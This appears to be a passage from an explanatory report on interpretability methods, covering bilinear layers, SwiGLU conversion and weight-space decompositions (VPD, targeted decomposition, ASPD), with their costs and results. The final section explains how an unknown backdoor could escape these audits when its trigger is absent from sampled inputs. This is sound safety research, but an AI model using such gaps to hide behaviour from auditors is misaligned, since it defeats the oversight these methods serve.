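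Pearce and colleagues made their own comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. It included ReGLU, a gated layer whose nonlinear function is ReLU. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With the same data, the SwiGLU model gave the correct token about 1.6% more probability on average, and it reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. But a bilinear layer trains faster because it has one less step to compute, so with equal training time the difference nearly disappears. The researchers saw the same pattern at the other sizes they tried, but note that a more efficient implementation could change the timings. Using bilinear layers would therefore reduce performance only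 a little when training text is plentiful, and somewhat more when it is scarce.

These models still used ordinary softmax attention. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports on 500-million-parameter models, trained on FineWeb, whose attention is also bilinear. They needed about 4% more data to match the loss of the usual architecture. Because of several caveats, loganriggs's own estimate ranges from about 15% worse to 10% better. This is an informal result from one researcher, and no one appears to have published a comparison for much larger models.

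Bilinear networks compare less favourably on image classification. Abohwo and Mosen trained two-layer networks with different gates. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network reached 84.6% accuracy and the SwiGLU network 86.8%. On handwritten digits, both reached 97.8%, but the bilinear network's loss was about twice as high because it gave the correct digit less probability.

### A gate that is almost bilinear

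Abohwo and Mosen designed an activation function called Signed Quadratic Shrink to improve performance while keeping the weights readable. It changes one of the two factors that a bilinear layer multiplies:

$$(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{t - c\,\mathrm{sgn}(t)}{1 + \lambda|t|}$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}(t)$ is −1 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise, and the published settings are $c = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If both were 0, the layer would be bilinear. The denominator shrinks large values, so $\sigma(1)$ is 0.66, $\sigma(10)$ is about 1.67, and no input gives a value of 2 or more. The aim is to avoid the very large and very small gradients that arise when outputs grow with the square of the input.

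The new gate reached 86.2% on Fashion-MNIST, which closes most of the gap to SwiGLU. In a language model trained on TinyStories, it had the lowest final loss of the five gates tested, 1.9020, and the bilinear gate had the highest, 1.9065. That difference is less than half a percent in probability, and the paper gives averages over repeated runs only for the image tasks. The language model had four layers and a width of 128, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds in larger models.

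The new gate also ran slightly faster than the bilinear layer at the largest size timed, taking 16.1 milliseconds compared with 16.7. A bilinear layer needs less arithmetic, so the difference presumably comes from how the two were programmed.

The sum of squares computed from $W$ and $V$ does not exactly match the modified layer's output. If both factors of a neuron are 10, a bilinear layer outputs 100, while the modified layer outputs about 16.7. If both are 0.1, the outputs are 0.01 and about 0.0086. The sum of squares is therefore too large by a factor of 6 in the first case and 1.17 in the second.

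The eigenvalue bound no longer holds either. Two neurons may cancel exactly in the bilinear layer, but the new gate can shrink them by different amounts and leave a remainder that the eigenvalues don't account for. Because $\sigma$ stays between −2 and 2, each neuron's output is at most twice the size of its other factor. This still gives a provable bound, but it is usually loose because it bounds every neuron separately.

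### Converting a trained model

A developer who already has a model with SwiGLU may not need to start again. SwiGLU uses the function

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-\beta t}}$$

usually with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function is simply $t/2$, which is linear, so the layer becomes bilinear. Lowering $\beta$ gradually gives the weights time to adapt. For $t = -2$, for example, the function's value moves from −0.24 at $\beta = 1$ to −0.54 at $\beta = 0.5$ and −1 at $\beta = 0$.

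Pearce and colleagues tried this conversion on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ to 0 over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million, all on a single GPU. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on the same text without the conversion, which means about 5% less probability for the correct token. The gap was still shrinking when training ended. They tried only one schedule and used about 0.013% as much text as the pretraining, so a longer conversion would probably do better.

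The converted model differs from the original, and fine-tuning might weaken or remove a hidden behaviour, so a proof about the converted weights guarantees nothing about the original ones. The developer would have to deploy the converted model to benefit from the proof. The conversion also leaves softmax attention and normalisation in place, so the algebra is exact for each MLP layer on its own but not for the whole network.

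### The largest bilinear models trained and analysed

TinyLlama is the largest of these models with bilinear layers, but Pearce and colleagues report no analysis of its converted weights. The largest bilinear models trained from scratch in this line of research appear to be the 500-million-parameter models trained on FineWeb.

The largest model that researchers have analysed from its weights has 335 million parameters. They studied one of its 16 layers, using output directions from a sparse autoencoder. The largest language model that researchers have treated as a single polynomial in its entirety is a two-layer attention-only model with 2.9 million parameters.

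In the 335-million-parameter model, building one interaction matrix and finding its eigenvectors takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations. Doing this for all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder takes about 3 × 10¹⁴. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the model took about 6 × 10¹⁹, or 200,000 times as many. Computing power therefore doesn't explain why the analysed models are smaller. Finding meaningful output directions and interpreting thousands of sets of eigenvectors is harder than the computation.

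### What it cost to decompose a small language model

Parameter decomposition began with toy models whose parts the researchers already knew. In 2025, Christensen and Riggs applied SPD, the method with random masks, to transformers. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, one was a toy model of induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. After "A B C A", for example, the model should predict "B". The decomposition identified the attention heads responsible. Christensen and Riggs also applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. But Bushnaq and colleagues report that no one applying SPD had measured whether the decomposition still holds when the parts to remove are chosen to do damage.

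VPD was the first of these methods to decompose a full language model, though that model has 67 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) gives rules for counting the arithmetic operations in a decomposition run. By these rules, a VPD run with the published settings takes roughly 10²⁰ operations. Training the language model took about 2 × 10¹⁹, so decomposing it took around five times as much computation as training it. The causal importance function accounted for about two fifths of the decomposition's operations, and the search for harmful masks accounted for about a third. The estimate is rough, and nobody knows how the ratio would change in larger models. If it stayed the same, a company decomposing its largest model would need several times the computation used to train it.

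### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Vigouroux and Sharkey use less compute by looking only for the parts needed to process a chosen set of inputs. The set can be as small as one prompt or as broad as all code in one language. They leave everything else unexplained, in one catch-all part per weight matrix.

Running an ordinary decomposition on the chosen inputs alone isn't enough. Suppose a network computes $y = x_1 + x_2$, so its weights are $(1, 1)$, and the only chosen input is $(1, 0)$. A part with weights $(1, 50)$ gives the right output there, because nothing tests its second entry. Removing that part to erase the network's behaviour on $(1, 0)$ leaves weights of $(0, -49)$, which also changes the output on $(0, 1)$ from 1 to −49.

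Targeted decomposition therefore also trains on general text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can switch the catch-all parts partly or fully off, so the small parts have to reproduce the output without them. On general text, the catch-all parts stay fully on, and a penalty discourages the method from marking small parts as needed. In the example, the part $(1, 50)$ incurs this penalty because it would have to be fully on to give the right output on $(0, 1)$. The part $(1, 0)$ avoids the penalty because it has no effect on that input.

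In a toy model with 100 known mechanisms, the method found exactly the three mechanisms that process three chosen inputs. It took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

#### A model that only writes CSS

For a larger test, Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed. They chose CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, and removed the comments so that the method wouldn't pick up ordinary English. They found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition. The run used about 7% as much computing as the full decomposition, or roughly a third of what it took to train the model. It needed less computing because it had an eighth as many steps, fewer subcomponents to train and a much smaller importance function.

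With only these 1,638 subcomponents, the model's predictions on CSS had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original's, which means it gave tokens about 55% of the original's probability on average. On every other language tested, the divergence was 2 or more, which corresponds to 14% or less. Given English text, the model tended to predict "the" over and over.

Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text, so removing them all would harm more than the model's CSS predictions. The researchers looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Removing such subcomponents made the model worse at CSS without changing its predictions for other languages.

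The CSS-only model has some of the properties a proof needs, since it is an ordinary network with simpler weight matrices and uses the same parts for a whole class of inputs. But the catch-all parts it leaves out contain most of the original weights, so a bound on their possible effect would be far too large to be useful. The claim that these parts aren't needed for CSS is still based on sampled CSS files. Under the adversary from training, the divergence on CSS was 0.45, somewhat lower than for the full decomposition. The researchers don't report results under longer attacks, which did far more damage to the VPD decomposition.

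#### Swapping two memorised completions

The largest model in the study has 12 layers with 85 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The researchers chose just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to these completions stopped the model from producing them and changed its predictions on other text by a divergence of less than 0.01. When the researchers used only the two prompts, without general text, removing subcomponents had large side effects.

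They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The edited model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside ordinary code, while most predictions on other text barely changed. Training didn't optimise for this kind of edit, so its success is good evidence that the subcomponents match how the model stores the two completions. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that short memorised sequences are a relatively easy case and editing knowledge about the world will probably take more work.

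Their "worst case" measure of side effects is also weaker than its name suggests. For each subcomponent, it is the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens. The effect could be larger on a thousand of those tokens, and the measure doesn't cover text outside the sample.

#### What the chosen inputs leave out

The subcomponents that the method finds depend on the choice of inputs. In the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents using the two Python prompts, whereas the full decomposition has 1,708 active on the same prompts. The method may merge two subcomponents into one if they are always active together, and in the same proportion, on the chosen inputs. Any difference in what they do would appear only on other inputs.

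A network may also do the same job in two places. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that can copy a number through either of two attention layers. The decomposition missed many subcomponents involved in the copying, because one route is enough to reproduce the output and the penalty discourages keeping both. A preliminary check suggests that the CSS decomposition misses some duplicates too. Removing every part the method found could therefore leave the behaviour intact. Full decompositions may have the same problem, and no one has solved it for either kind of decomposition.

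### Tying weight parts to activation features

Cao and colleagues decomposed a much larger model with a method called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). VPD trains its parts mainly on their effect on the model's final output, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers. ASPD instead trains the parts of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's output on recorded activations.

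At the same time, it learns sparse features of the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one weight part. For an input $x$ to the matrix, the reconstructed output is

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. On average, 32 parts are on for each token. The pairing also helps with interpretation, because the texts that activate a feature show when its weight part is in use.

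The largest model they worked on was Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, but they decomposed only one of its matrices, the attention output matrix in layer 17. That matrix has about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model. The decomposition has 36,864 parts, which together contain about 300 million numbers, 18 times as many as the matrix itself. They also decomposed one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, which has more than two billion parameters.

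GPT-2 small is the only model for which they decomposed every attention and MLP matrix. They used 442,368 parts for the 72 matrices and trained on two billion tokens with four GPUs. They then used the result to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, and with ASPD they found weight parts that match several of those heads' known roles. Removing one query part and one key part from the weights greatly weakened one of the attention patterns involved.

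#### How readable the parts are

To test whether parts have recognisable meanings, the researchers gave a language model the same kind of odd-one-out test as in the VPD work, with four texts for one part and one text for another. Guessing would give a score of 0.20. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder whose features they treated as weight parts:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
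|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In the two larger models, VPD did little or no better than guessing. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised its score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small but only to 0.26 on Qwen. This is inconclusive evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models. Each run covered one matrix and used two billion tokens, compared with 13.1 billion for the published VPD decomposition. More training or better settings might help.

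The researchers also tested whether they could edit one feature of a matrix's output by deleting the weight parts that affect it most. In Qwen, deleting the parts found by ASPD produced a change 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as deleting random parts did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change was in the chosen feature, and the rest was in features that the edit should have left alone. One reason may be that a part has no effect in training when its feature is inactive, so training doesn't constrain how the part would respond to those inputs. Deleting the part from the weights changes the output on those inputs too.

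#### The requirements that ASPD drops

Cao and colleagues tried adding two of VPD's requirements to the transcoder, one at a time. The first requires that the parts nearly add up to the original weights, and the second requires that removing unneeded parts preserve the output. On Qwen, the transcoder's readability score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the first requirement and to 0.22 with a version of the second. The effects on VPD were mixed, so the researchers left both requirements out of ASPD.

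They still think the second requirement is valuable because it prevents feature splitting and should make parts easier to edit independently. Adapting it to ASPD would take considerable work, which they leave for the future, so it is unclear whether parts of a large model can be readable and also meet the requirements that connect them to the model's weights.

### The distance from deployed models

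The table shows how much of its largest models each method has covered:

| Method | Model | What it covered | Main dependence on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of bilinear layers | 335 million parameters | One layer, one output direction at a time | Sampled activations supply the output directions |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | All attention and MLP matrices | Training text determines the parts and when they are needed |
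| Targeted decomposition | 85 million weights in 12 layers | The parts that two prompts need | The user chooses the inputs to explain |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | All attention and MLP matrices | Recorded activations determine the parts |
| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion parameters | One matrix | Recorded activations determine the parts |

Mistral Large 4, a deployed model, reportedly has about 1.05 trillion parameters. That is about 16,000 times as many as the model that VPD decomposed, and about 2,000 times as many as the largest bilinear models trained from scratch.

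Targeted decomposition may be computationally feasible on much larger models if the chosen inputs are narrow enough. The run on two Python prompts used about 250 million tokens of general text, roughly a fiftieth of what VPD used. Someone who wants to remove one memorised sequence may not need to understand the rest of the model, and can test the edit on ordinary text before relying on it.

An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor is in a worse position. If the chosen inputs don't include the trigger, targeted decomposition leaves the backdoor's weights in the catch-all parts by design. ASPD learns its features from recorded activations, so a trigger that never occurs in them may have no feature. Its parts also don't have to sum to the original matrix, so they may omit the backdoor's weights. A VPD decomposition includes those weights somewhere in its sum, and training keeps the unexplained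 remainder small. Both newer methods work on larger models partly because they drop this requirement, which holds regardless of which inputs are sampled.
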